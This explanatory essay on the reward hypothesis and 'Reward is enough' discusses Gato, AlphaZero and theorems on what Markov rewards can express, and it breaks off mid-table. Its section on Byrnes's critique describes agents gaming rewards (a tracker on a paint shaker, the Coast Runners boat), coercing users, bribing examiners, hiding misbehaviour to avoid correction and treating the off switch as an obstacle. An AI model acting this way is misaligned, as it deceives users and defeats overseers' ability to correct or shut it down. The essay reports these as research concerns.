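# Whether one reward function can train a general agent, and what Gato and later multi-task agents show

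## Rewards, tasks and three meanings of "one reward function"

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program learns to act from the scores it receives for what it does. It has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go and chess, and AI companies now use it to train language models. The *agent* is whatever makes the decisions. The *environment* is everything else, including the agent's body if it has one. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) counts sensors and motors as parts of the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action. The *history* is the full sequence of observations and actions so far, and the *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed.

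A *reward function* assigns a number, the reward, to what happens at each step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode or a lifetime. Later rewards usually count for less, because the second is multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the third by γ², and so on.

Take a cleaning robot in a kitchen with a dirty plate in the sink and a dirty counter, which it can wipe from anywhere in the room. Its designers award 1 point for washing the plate and 2 for wiping the counter. Over three steps the robot drives to the sink (0 points), washes the plate (1) and wipes the counter (2). With γ = 0.9 the return is

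0 + (0.9 × 1) + (0.81 × 2) = 2.52.

If the robot wipes the counter first, then drives to the sink and washes the plate, the return is 2 + 0 + (0.81 × 1) = 2.81. The chores are the same, but the big reward comes sooner. The two orders tie at 3 when γ = 1. When γ = 0, only the first step counts, so driving to the sink is worth nothing. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives a milder case: at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 from 15 steps away and 0.84 from 17, enough to favour the shorter route. Most environments involve some luck, so the agent aims for the policy with the highest average return.

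Somebody had to choose the points in this arithmetic, such as making a counter worth two plates. That is true in the formal set-up that Silver and colleagues use, where the environment sends the reward to the agent as a special observation. It is also true in another version that Murphy draws, where the agent computes the reward internally by comparing its situation with its goal.

### The claim

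Some researchers hold that the only goal a general AI system needs is a mapping from states of the world to value. On this view, an agent that is told how good each state is will acquire whatever abilities it needs to reach the good ones.

This claim draws on two hypotheses that are easily confused. The *reward hypothesis*, which Murphy quotes from Richard Sutton, is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single number. The *reward-is-enough hypothesis* of Silver and colleagues is that an agent that maximises one such number in a rich enough environment will develop intelligence along the way. A person can accept either without the other. A hospital could express "correct diagnosis" as a score and still find that no program learns medicine from it. A program that became very capable by maximising one odd score might be useless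 to anybody who wanted something else done.

In the claim, the word "only" means that the mapping from states to value is the only one of the agent's several components where the designers have to specify a goal. *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, a 2022 essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes the idealised agent behind the claim. This agent has sensors and actuators, a procedure that keeps its estimate of the world up to date, and a model that simulates the future each plan would bring about. A built-in function assigns a value to any simulated future, and the agent carries out the plan with the highest value.

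In reinforcement learning, "value" usually means a forecast of the return from this point on. The robot standing in the dirty kitchen has received no reward yet, but under the counter-first policy the value of its position is already 2.81. The claim uses the word in its everyday sense of how good a state is, which is closer to reward.

### Three meanings, one robot

"One reward function" can mean a *fixed reward*, a single unchanging signal in one rich environment. Silver and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness, which they suggest a human could judge by occasional inspection. To score well, the robot would have to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, remember where they are, follow conversation well enough to foresee a mess, and encourage young children to make less mess. It gets no separate reward for language or social skill, so it develops those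 abilities only if they help keep the kitchen clean.

This robot is hard to steer. If a user asks it to cook dinner, its reward gives it no reason to comply, since cooking makes a mess. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, concede that pursuing a single signal does not, on the face of it, give users a general-purpose AI they can direct as they want.

A *task-conditioned reward* handles this by taking the current task as an input. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the reward as r_g(s, a), where g is the task, s the state and a the action. One policy receives the history and the task, and the designer seeks the policy with the highest total reward, averaged over many environments and tasks. If g is "wash the plate", the robot earns its point at the sink and nothing at the counter. The same three-step routine earns zero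 if g is "lay the table".

Formally this is one function, but only in a weak sense, because any set of scoring rules becomes a single function once the task's name is added as an input. Zhu assumes that r_g is given, and notes that designing it is an engineering problem in its own right, in which a robot's reward might combine task success with time, energy use and safety. Murphy describes a simpler kind of reward that needs no new rule for each goal, in which the reward is 1 when the current state matches a goal state and 0 otherwise. This works for "plate in the rack" but less well for "a pleasant kitchen", because nobody can specify the state to be matched.

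The third possibility is a *learned evaluator*, a trained model that scores any outcome against an instruction or a standard. Murphy's example is MineCLIP, which was trained on a large collection of Minecraft videos paired with text. It scores how well a stretch of play in the video game matches a phrase such as "shear the sheep to obtain wool". Such a goal is hard to check from a single frame, so MineCLIP uses the last several. It converts the phrase and each frame into lists of numbers, averages the frames' lists, and uses the similarity between that average and the phrase's list as the reward.

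MineCLIP therefore does not use a *Markov reward*, one that depends only on the latest step. Some goals in the kitchen also need a reward that takes earlier steps into account. Suppose the instruction is to wipe the counter exactly twice. A clean counter looks the same after two wipes as after three, so a reward based only on the latest step can't distinguish the two cases.

The table applies all three meanings to the same behaviour: drive to the sink, wash the plate, wipe the counter. The numbers are invented, and those in the last row illustrate what a trained model might output.

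| Reward function | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Return (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: cleanliness | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.52 |
| Task-conditioned: "wash the plate" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Task-conditioned: "lay the table" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned evaluator: "get the kitchen ready for guests" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.78 |

MineCLIP takes a goal as input, just as a task-conditioned reward does, so the boundary between the two is blurry. They differ in where the score comes from. Hand-written rules can score only the tasks they cover, while a learned evaluator returns a score for any instruction, including ones nobody had in mind during its training, though that score may be wrong.

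*AGI will have learnt utility functions* argues that when goals are complicated, the evaluator has to be learned. Its example is a machine that maximises paperclips, but the same reasoning applies to the kitchen robot. If the designers define the reward over what the robot's camera sees, the robot scores for looking at a clean counter and loses the score when it turns away to wash up, and a new camera breaks the rule. If they define it over the robot's internal estimate of the kitchen, they have to know in advance how a system that is still learning will represent kitchens, and the rule breaks whenever that representation changes. The essay offers this as a sense of the difficulty, not a proof. It makes an exception for board games, where the rules define what a position is and anyone can compute who won.

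The learned evaluator has its own problem, though, because a planner that searches hard for high scores will tend to find the places where the evaluator is wrong. The essay is fairly optimistic that evaluators will improve along with the systems they guide. One reader objected in the comments that an agent with a broken evaluator could still act quite coherently in pursuit of something bizarre.

Silver and Sutton's own proposal belongs with the learned evaluators. They sketch a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single reward. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken if the user wants to get fitter, or return exam results if the user wants to learn Spanish. The user's satisfaction then corrects the network over time. They add that the whole arrangement could also be described as a fixed reward, the user's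 feedback, with the network as a means of earning it. Both descriptions are fair, which is a reason to check which number any given system was actually trained to increase.

### One algorithm and one network are something else

People also say "one system learned all of this" when the tasks shared a learning method rather than a reward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, is the standard example. Its reward in Go is 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. DeepMind applied the same method to chess and shogi, and in each game the program found strategies suited to that game. But each game had its own training run and its own network, and the Go network cannot play chess. DeepMind's early Atari agents also used one learning method for all the video games, with a new network for each. These results are strong evidence that the algorithms are general, but each agent they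 produced was a specialist, good at one task.

By contrast, Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022, is a *generalist*, a single network that uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to play Atari games, caption images, chat and move a robot arm. It learned by copying recorded behaviour, with no reward to maximise.

In the kitchen, one algorithm would mean running the same training program twice, to produce a dishwashing robot and a separate floor-sweeping robot. One network would mean a single robot that does both jobs, however it learned them. Either could use a fixed, task-conditioned or learned reward, or no reward at all. Success with a single algorithm, network or reward function therefore doesn't count as success with the other two.

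### What the agent learns from

*Behaviour cloning* means training a policy to predict the actions in recorded demonstrations. If a human operator reached for the sponge at some point in a recording, training makes the policy more likely to reach for the sponge at that point. Training does not use reward directly, so the policy learns to copy clumsy habits in the recordings as well as good ones.

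*Offline reinforcement learning* also starts from a fixed set of recorded experience, but the recordings include rewards, and the aim is to maximise them. The robot can learn to favour recorded actions that led to a clean kitchen over those that led to a broken plate. It cannot try actions missing from the recordings, so its estimates for those actions remain guesses.

In *online reinforcement learning*, the agent acts in the environment and learns from the reward for its own behaviour, including its mistakes. It can discover things no demonstrator did, but this takes a great deal of trial and error.

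Silver and Sutton define a reinforcement learning algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, from its own interaction with the environment. Read strictly, this definition covers only online reinforcement learning. But they allow the agent to adjust its behaviour by any means, so an agent that did so in response to feedback during a single conversation would qualify even if its weights stayed the same.

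Real systems mix these methods. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes formal mathematical proofs, started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and then, according to Silver and Sutton, generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. Describing it as "trained with reinforcement learning" is accurate but omits the human proofs it started from. A cloned policy can also depend indirectly on rewards, when the demonstrator it copies was an agent that learned from them.

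### What the evidence has to answer

The goals for the plate and the counter can clearly be expressed as rewards. The "exactly twice" goal can too, but only if the reward is allowed to depend on the history. Some goals may not be expressible as a reward at all.

A reward function can express a goal correctly and still be hard to learn from. If a robot gets a reward of 1 for a spotless kitchen and 0 for anything less, but starts out moving at random, it may never receive the 1. Murphy calls this the problem of sparse reward.

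Researchers usually test whether the skill carries over to new tasks by using a *held-out task*, one that they kept out of training. A related measure is *transfer*, the change in performance on one task that comes from training on others. Transfer can be negative, for example if learning to sweep makes the robot worse at washing up.

Silver and Sutton write that earlier reinforcement learning agents mastered closed problems with precisely defined rewards but did not progress to open-ended ones, which have many rewards that all seem ill-defined. An *open-ended goal* is one for which no complete test of success can be written in advance, such as "Make this a kitchen that people like to cook in." A learned evaluator will give the kitchen a score, but someone still has to check whether the household agrees with it.

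## The argument that one simple reward is enough

The argument grew out of Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the idea that people can state any goal as a number to maximise. In a set of lecture slides, Sutton describes reward as "goals in terms of experience", which helps explain the appeal. A learning program receives the number alongside everything else it observes, so it can learn to predict the number and then to raise it, whereas it can't do much with the words "keep the kitchen clean".

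Silver and colleagues point out that a single reward number can represent trade-offs between objectives and between the present and the future, as well as a taste for risk or an aversion to it. A person can also supply the reward by hand, such as with a thumbs-up, which covers "I'll know it when I see it" goals. There are formal limits to what one number can express, and one published reply to their paper is titled *Scalar reward is not enough* ("scalar" means a single number).

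The reward-is-enough hypothesis is a separate claim, as David Silver and his co-authors explain in a footnote. They also distinguish it from the much weaker claim that a designer can, in principle, produce any behaviour with a reward tailored to it. For example, an agent rewarded for each object it identifies correctly will learn to identify objects. Their hypothesis is that abilities appear without being rewarded directly, because they help the agent earn a reward for something else. They add that many different rewards would work.

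### The squirrel and the pebble collector

The first example from Silver and colleagues is a squirrel whose reward is a full stomach. To stay fed, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the spot, and bluff about it so that other squirrels don't steal the nuts. Nobody rewards the squirrel for memory or bluffing. The researchers think that pursuing the one reward explains why each ability exists and how the abilities come to work together. If a designer trained memory and bluffing separately, somebody would then have to combine them.

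"Reward is enough" also gives a silly-sounding example, in which an agent gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this well, the agent might need to find pebble beaches, understand how tides move pebbles, use vehicles, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles and perhaps found a pebble-collecting corporation. If even this reward requires language and engineering, the choice of reward can't matter very much.

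Silver and colleagues also apply the argument to general intelligence, which they define as the ability to achieve a variety of goals flexibly in different contexts. Some researchers formalise this with a set of environments and measure the agent across all of them. Silver and colleagues instead propose "a singular reward in a single, complex environment". For example, a fruit-eating animal meets a new tree every day and may also get injured or face a drought. These challenges all arise within one continuous life, without being labelled as separate tasks. An agent trained on hundreds of separately labelled tasks, like Gato, therefore does not directly test the 2021 argument, however well it does.

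The argument has three premises:

1. Doing well in a rich environment takes many abilities.
2. Maximising almost any reward in that environment takes those abilities.
3. A learning agent can in practice get close enough to the maximum to acquire them.

The main hypothesis depends only on the first two claims, because it concerns any agent that maximises its reward, however it came to do so. The claim about learning is a separate conjecture. Silver and colleagues accept that a good agent might need undiscovered algorithms, so the hypothesis could be true even if no existing program can make use of it.

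### How much the environment contributes

Squirrels live in the same world as people but have no language, so a rich environment and a simple reward evidently don't produce every ability in every creature. Silver and colleagues answer that different rewards in different environments lead to different kinds of intelligence, such as bat echolocation and whale song. They also count the body as part of the environment, and a squirrel's body and situation differ from a person's.

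The answer is fair, but it leaves the term "rich environment" vague. Richness depends on the agent's senses, its limbs and who it can talk to, as well as on the landscape. Similarly, Roitblat (2021) argues in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* that a mouse put in a cave will not learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat. Evolution might need millions of years to produce anything similar, and it might adapt mice to caves some other way.

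For artificial agents, the practical difficulty is finding a rich enough environment. According to unsigned slides from a 2025 reinforcement learning course at McGill University, the natural world is rich enough and some simulated worlds might be, but most environments in reinforcement learning research are "definitely NOT rich enough".

### Whether a simple reward needs clever behaviour

Suppose the pebble collector can pick up 10 pebbles a day by hand, forever. Or it can spend 100 days building a dredger, collecting nothing, and then gather 1,000 a day. (These numbers are invented.) With a daily discount factor γ, the returns are

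by hand: 10 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10 / (1 − γ)

with the dredger: γ¹⁰⁰ × 1,000 / (1 − γ).

| γ | By hand | With the dredger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,000 | about 36,600 |
| 0.95 | 200 | about 118 |

Building the dredger earns more discounted reward only if γ¹⁰⁰ is greater than 0.01, which means γ above roughly 0.955. Below that, the best possible pebble collector never learns any engineering, because engineering wouldn't increase its discounted reward. The reward is +1 per pebble in both cases, so "almost any reward" has to mean almost any reward combined with a long enough planning horizon.

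The paper also gives battery life as an example of a single goal. A robot could get most of the possible reward by parking on its charger, which takes little intelligence. To get more, it would have to guard against power cuts, unpaid electricity bills and an owner who wants to sell it, and that could take a great deal of intelligence. The claim that simple rewards require sophisticated abilities is therefore most convincing for an agent very near the maximum reward, so the argument depends heavily on whether an agent can learn to get that close.

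### Whether an agent would learn it

A learner can get stuck at a *local optimum*, a way of behaving that every small change makes worse, even though some very different behaviour would be much better. Collecting pebbles by hand could easily be one, because the agent collects no pebbles while it is building a dredger. If building the dredger takes 20 correct steps in order, the agent gets the same reward for getting 19 steps right as for getting none right. If it picks each step at random from 10 actions, it has one chance in 10²⁰ of getting the whole sequence right.

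Silver and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee of *sample efficiency*, meaning that an agent needs little experience to learn something. They accept that the speed of learning depends on the environment, the algorithm and its built-in assumptions, and that one can construct environments in which learning fails. But they argue that an agent can learn from more than the reward. It can learn to forecast its return, which lets it learn from reaching a promising situation before any reward arrives. It can also build a model that predicts what it will observe next, plan with that model, and watch other agents. All of these help, but Silver and colleagues describe efficient learning in complex environments as a challenge they have taken on, and they don't claim to have solved it.

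Animals support this argument less than they seem to, because some of what they know is not learned during their lifetimes. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had time to learn anything, and Silver and colleagues accept that such knowledge must be innate. They suggest that evolution can itself count as reward maximisation, with reproductive success as the reward. On this view, evolution produces the brain an animal is born with, and the animal then builds on it by learning. This preserves the principle, but it means that even a squirrel's abilities depend on an enormous amount of trial and error. An artificial agent also needs a starting point, which must come from its designers, human data or a very long search.

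### AlphaZero, and Roitblat's criticism

The best evidence in the 2021 paper is AlphaZero. Earlier researchers had divided Go into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, with a different objective for each, and had great trouble combining the parts. AlphaZero learned only from a reward for winning or losing. It found new opening sequences, learned to play safe when ahead, and picked up skills that nobody had properly formalised, such as balancing influence against territory.

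That shows that one reward can produce many abilities it doesn't specify, already working together. It is much weaker evidence about general intelligence, since all of those abilities are for playing a board game. Silver and colleagues themselves call Go a simple environment and describe their other examples, Atari games and robotic gripping, as far narrower than anything an animal faces.

Roitblat argues that AlphaZero had a lot of help from its designers, who gave it the rules, a method for searching through possible moves, and a network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move. It never had to learn that it was playing a game, that players take turns, or that its only options were moves in the game. In his view, much of the intelligence belongs to the people who formulated Go as this kind of problem, and a general intelligence would have to formulate problems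 for itself.

Some of this help later proved unnecessary. Silver's later work at DeepMind included a system that mastered these games without knowing the rules beforehand, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*. But people still chose the problem and supplied the board.

Roitblat also says that reward can only select among actions that already exist. That is true of single moves, which AlphaZero's designers supplied, but not of sequences of moves, since AlphaZero found new openings that no one had given it.

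Roitblat's broader objection is that the thesis is "so vague as to be almost meaningless". As he reads it, Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success at goals by reward, and then explain intelligence as reward maximisation. He compares this to a Molière character who says opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. He also compares it to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's account of language, which Noam Chomsky attacked for assuming that some past reward must lie behind anything a person says. Roitblat adds that some abilities may be side effects, using an example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. The decorated triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice look purposeful, but they exist only because arches leave gaps.

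The best reply is that perception, memory and language can be defined without mentioning reward. The claim that an agent rewarded only for collecting pebbles will learn to talk is therefore empirical, and it might well be false. The first reader to comment on Roitblat's article also called his target a straw man, saying that DeepMind's researchers don't believe that brains start out blank. The gazelle example supports that reader. But an earlier paper on AlphaZero, with some of the same authors, supports Roitblat, because it claimed that AlphaZero learned *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate.

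The objection that the thesis can't be proved wrong is partly right. If an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles never learns to speak, a defender can say that the environment was too simple, the algorithm too weak or the training too short. A failure could count against the thesis only if someone specified all three in advance. Until then, the thesis works better as a research programme than as a prediction. The McGill lecturer calls the paper "a thought experiment", which seems about right.

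### Why not just copy people?

Silver and colleagues also consider whether anything other than reward could be enough. They reject prediction on its own because an agent that can foresee what will happen still has no basis for choosing what to do. They reject supervised learning from human data (training a program to reproduce human answers or actions) because it can't optimise for non-human goals in non-human environments and may limit the agent to what people in the data already do.

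"Reward is enough" is nearly as sceptical of offline learning, which it says may only be enough for problems that the recorded data already largely solves. For example, a huge dataset of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut-harvesting machine. An agent that acts for itself can concentrate on its current problem, find out where its knowledge is wrong, and try behaviour that doesn't appear in the data. Gato learned entirely from recorded data, so it is a useful test of how far offline learning can go.

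This is a good argument about how capable an agent can become, but a weaker one about how broad its abilities will be. In 2021 Silver and colleagues granted that predicting text had brought significant success with language, but they doubted that it would be sufficient. They argued that people use language while looking at and handling things, that they use it to get results (a salesperson adapts it to sell more), and that no body of text covers every new situation. Four years later, Silver and Sutton wrote that language models had reached a "sweeping level of generality". They acknowledged that earlier reinforcement learning had succeeded more narrowly, and that the field had largely dropped learning by trial and error as a result. The broadest systems of that period had learned mostly by imitating people.

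Silver and Sutton answer that imitation has a limit and that the field is approaching it. They say most of the high-quality human data is used up or soon will be, and that progress from supervised learning alone is slowing, though they give no figures for the slowdown. Their better argument is historical. A program trained to reason like people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem with spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these by running experiments and finding out they were wrong, which a program that only copies them can't do.

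### Rewards from the world, adjusted by users

By 2025 the emphasis had moved from reward towards interaction. The McGill lecturer suggested a revision beneath the paper's title, "Maybe better: Interaction + Goals are enough". This version includes the environment's contribution, which addresses part of Roitblat's complaint. It also leaves open whether a goal has to be a single number.

Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay is largely about where the reward should come from. When an expert reads a language model's answer and scores it, the expert is guessing what would happen if somebody acted on it. The model then can't learn any strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. Silver and Sutton want *grounded rewards*, which measure consequences. In their example, an expert who scores a cake recipe in advance is only predicting the result, while somebody who eats the cake and reports whether it was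 tasty gives a grounded reward. People can still supply the reward, as long as they are reporting on something that happened to them. Other grounded signals include exam results, profits, energy consumption and the level of carbon dioxide in the air.

They mention the 2021 hypothesis only cautiously here, as "an argument" that a single signal might be sufficient for broad intelligence. A superb pebble collector would be as hard to steer as the cleaning robot that has no reason to cook dinner, so they propose the user-guided reward network described earlier, which they present as optimisation on two levels. In a simple version, the reward for "improve my fitness" might be

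r = w₁ × (heart-rate score) + w₂ × (hours of sleep) + w₃ × (steps taken).

The agent acts to increase r. A slower process adjusts the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ to increase the user's reported satisfaction. If the user is exhausted and complains, this process lowers the weight on steps. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human feedback could steer a lot of independent learning this way. They also see it as a safety measure, because people could change the reward of a paperclip-making agent when they started to worry, well before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

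Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on how to give such agents the motives their designers intend, thinks this would fail badly. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees with Silver and Sutton that the future of powerful AI is reinforcement learning, but he objects to the rewards. If "steps taken" means steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker or threaten the user into exercising. An agent with five years to teach somebody Spanish could gather money by any means available, in case it is useful later, or bribe the examiner. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent can coerce the user into giving good feedback.

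He thinks adjusting the weights doesn't help if every setting leads a capable agent to do something terrible. He imagines a hundred weights on a hundred signals and calls this "a 100-dimensional snake pit".

The disagreement turns on whether people can still correct the agent once it can see the correction coming. Suppose the agent plans to maximise r with today's weights, and it predicts that the user will find out about the paint shaker and complain. The weights will then change, and from that point on the agent will do less of what today's r rewards. By today's standard that is a loss, so a good enough planner has a reason to hide the paint shaker. The designers could make the user's satisfaction the agent's real goal instead. Then a change of weights is no longer a loss, but the satisfaction report becomes the thing to tamper with. (All of this assumes that the agent ends up pursuing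 its reward, and trained agents don't always do that.)

Byrnes accepts that the usual fix for these problems works for now. Researchers train an agent, see it do something silly, switch it off, change the reward and try again. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent scored points by spinning in circles while on fire, and the designers of such an agent can edit the reward. He expects this to keep working until agents are good enough at planning to treat the off switch as another obstacle. In replies to comments on the post, he limits the argument to systems whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. Language models get most of their habits from human text, so he worries less about them in this respect.

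Byrnes argues mostly from examples, and he challenges anyone to write a reward function that he can't find a way to game. This doesn't prove that none exists, and he thinks a solution probably does. Silver, in a podcast that Byrnes quotes, says he doesn't claim to have the answers. Sutton is more dismissive, asking in a talk why people already feel threatened by AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes reasonably replies that Sutton, in his own essay, reasons confidently about AIs that don't exist yet.

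One obvious fix is to reward only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. Byrnes thinks this might well reduce the danger, but would sacrifice the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. The same trade-off applies to the pebble collector, which stays on the beach picking up pebbles when γ is 0.95 but starts building machinery when γ is 0.99.

### The bets placed in 2026

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run his own company in London, Ineffable Intelligence. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes the company's aim of building an "endlessly learning superintelligence" that works out the foundations of all knowledge for itself. Folha de Pernambuco reported that Silver told WIRED human data is like a fossil fuel that provided an incredible shortcut, while systems that learn for themselves are like a renewable source.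 Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) describes the plan as applying AlphaZero's logic on a much larger scale.

Investors put $1.1 billion into Ineffable Intelligence in April at a valuation of about $5 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. One of the six is Junhyuk Oh, who led reinforcement learning on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, and will do the same job at the new company. The funding shows investors' confidence in Silver, but it isn't evidence for the hypothesis. Exame noted in April that the company had no established commercial product.

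Sutton has also co-founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. They discuss it in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast from Sequoia Capital, the investment firm that, according to Folha de Pernambuco, led the funding talks for Silver's company. Sutton still calls having a goal a central part of intelligence. He estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake".

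Their reason is what they call the *big world hypothesis*, which says that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's picture of it is always an approximation and needs constant updating. If they are right, AlphaZero is a poor guide to what comes next. Its practice games were exactly like real ones because the rules of Go describe the game completely, whereas nobody can write an exact simulator of a pebble beach.

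## What theorems show a single reward can express

Writing one reward function for any number of tasks is easy. The designers put the task g into the state, alongside everything else the agent needs to know, and define

R((s, g), a) = r_g(s, a).

The task stays the same throughout an episode, so the return under R equals the return under r_g, and a policy that is optimal for R is optimal for every task. (A network too small for that has to sacrifice some tasks, and then it matters how large each task's scores are.)

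This is just a task-conditioned reward, so someone still has to write a scoring rule for every task. It is harder to say whether a person with a particular goal can always find a reward function that expresses it.

### When the present state is not enough

A kitchen robot tells Ana on Monday that it will save her the last slice of cake, and on Tuesday a guest asks for it. Handing over the cake would be fine if the robot had made no promise, but the kitchen looks the same whether or not it did. As with the counter that had to be wiped exactly twice, a reward based only on the present state is the same in both cases.

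Whether an agent needs only a mapping from states of the world to value therefore depends on what counts as a state. Such a mapping is not enough if a state is only what the robot's camera shows now. But if the designers add a line to the state that reads "cake promised to Ana", the mapping can subtract points for giving the cake to someone else.

### Five conditions on a goal

Sutton's reward hypothesis does not define "goal". In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) define the term and work out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express.

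The theorems start from preferences instead of numbers. Because of chance, a policy can lead to many possible histories. Economists call the probability distribution over these histories a lottery. A goal is a ranking of lotteries. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some point in time onwards, its lottery always ranks at least as high as the other's.

The first four conditions, or axioms, come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory:

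1. *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent. This rules out answering "I can't compare these".
2. *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. This rules out going in circles, such as preferring cake to fruit, fruit to cheese and cheese to cake.
3. *Independence.* Suppose A is at least as good as B. Then a coin that gives A on heads and C on tails is at least as good as one that gives B on heads and C on tails, whatever C is and however the coin is weighted. This rules out valuing an outcome differently because of what else might have happened.
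4. *Continuity.* If A is the best of three, B the middle and C the worst, some weighted coin between A and C is exactly as good as B. This rules out absolute priorities. Somebody who would accept no chance of injuring a child, however tiny, for the sake of a cleaner counter breaks this axiom.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences meet these four conditions, there is a function u that assigns a number to every history, and the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average u. Designers can use u to define a reward for each step. When step t follows history h, the reward is u(h·t) − u(h), the change in u from that step. These rewards add up to u for the whole history. But calculating each one may require a perfect memory of everything that has happened so far.

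To get a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom called *temporal γ-indifference*. Take a step t and two possible futures, A and B, and write t·A for "t, then A". In the simplest case there are two fair coins. The first gives t·A on heads and B on tails. The second gives t·B on heads and A on tails. Both coins offer an even chance of A or B, and both include the step t half the time. They differ only in which future t comes before, and the axiom requires the person not to care. If later things count for less, the coins have to be weighted to compensate:

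[1/(1 + γ)] (t·A) + [γ/(1 + γ)] B ~ [1/(1 + γ)] (t·B) + [γ/(1 + γ)] A

Here ~ means "is exactly as good as", and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that may differ from one step t to another. Replacing each lottery with its average u and rearranging gives

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

So an earlier step may shrink the gap between two futures, but it can't widen or reverse it. The example of Ana's cake violates this axiom, because giving the cake to the guest is normally better than refusing, but after the promise it is worse.

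The theorem now takes one line. Let A be any history h and let B be the empty history, which has u = 0. Then t·B is just t. Write r(t) for u(t), and the equation becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

The value of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. For the cleaning robot's three steps, this gives 0 + 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × 2) = 2.52, the same return as before. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, that any Markov reward produces preferences that meet all five axioms. A goal can therefore be expressed by a Markov reward if and only if it meets the five axioms.

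This result doesn't establish that people's goals obey the axioms. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that human choices break the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from pursuing it well, so a person can choose badly and still have a goal that obeys the axioms. That distinction is fair, but it makes it hard to learn people's goals by watching what they do.

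### Exactly one lamp

Two years earlier, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had found a simpler failure. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, they imagine a designer, Alice, who wants to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards. One kind of task is a set of acceptable policies. Alice wants all of these to be optimal and all other policies to be worse.

Suppose a robot visits the kitchen and then the hall, and in each room it switches the lamp on or off. Its state is the room it is in. Alice wants exactly one lamp on and doesn't mind which. Let k be the reward for the robot's action in the kitchen and h the reward for its action in the hall.

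| Kitchen lamp | Hall lamp | Acceptable? | Return (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | yes | k_on + h_off |
| off | on | yes | k_off + h_on |
| on | on | no | k_on + h_on |
| off | off | no | k_off + h_off |

Suppose both acceptable policies, on/off and off/on, are optimal. Then "on" and "off" must both be optimal actions in the kitchen, because one policy chooses "on" there and the other chooses "off". The same is true in the hall. Leaving both lamps on is therefore optimal, and so is leaving both off. Abel and colleagues call this an entailment, because making the good policies optimal makes the bad ones optimal as well.

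No reward function works here even if Alice lets the two acceptable policies earn different returns, as long as both must earn more than the other two. The first two returns in the table have the same sum as the last two, so the first two can't both be higher than the last two. Discounting multiplies the hall's rewards by γ, which doesn't change the argument.

Memory does help if the robot's state in the hall includes what it did in the kitchen. Alice can then give a reward of 1 for doing the opposite in the hall and 0 for doing the same, so both acceptable policies receive 1 and both unacceptable ones receive 0. Bowling and colleagues trace the original failure to a violation of their fifth axiom, since switching on the kitchen lamp makes "hall off" the better future and switching it off makes "hall on" better. The cake example fails for the same reason, and adding memory fixes it too.

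The repair can give the agent much more to learn. Tracking 20 separate yes-or-no facts multiplies the number of states by 2²⁰, or about a million, and the agent has to learn what to do in all of them. Abel and colleagues give this kind of growth as one reason to care about Markov rewards.

To see how common such failures are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. So the lamp example isn't a rare exception. But random sets of policies are nothing like the goals people have, so the experiment doesn't show how often real goals will lack a matching reward.

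### A limit on average safety

Even with memory, a single reward can't express some goals. For example, designers might want as much main reward as possible, provided that the *expected* safety score is at least 0. Bowling and colleagues analyse a problem of this type, and the example here is a simpler version with invented numbers.

| Option | Main reward | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
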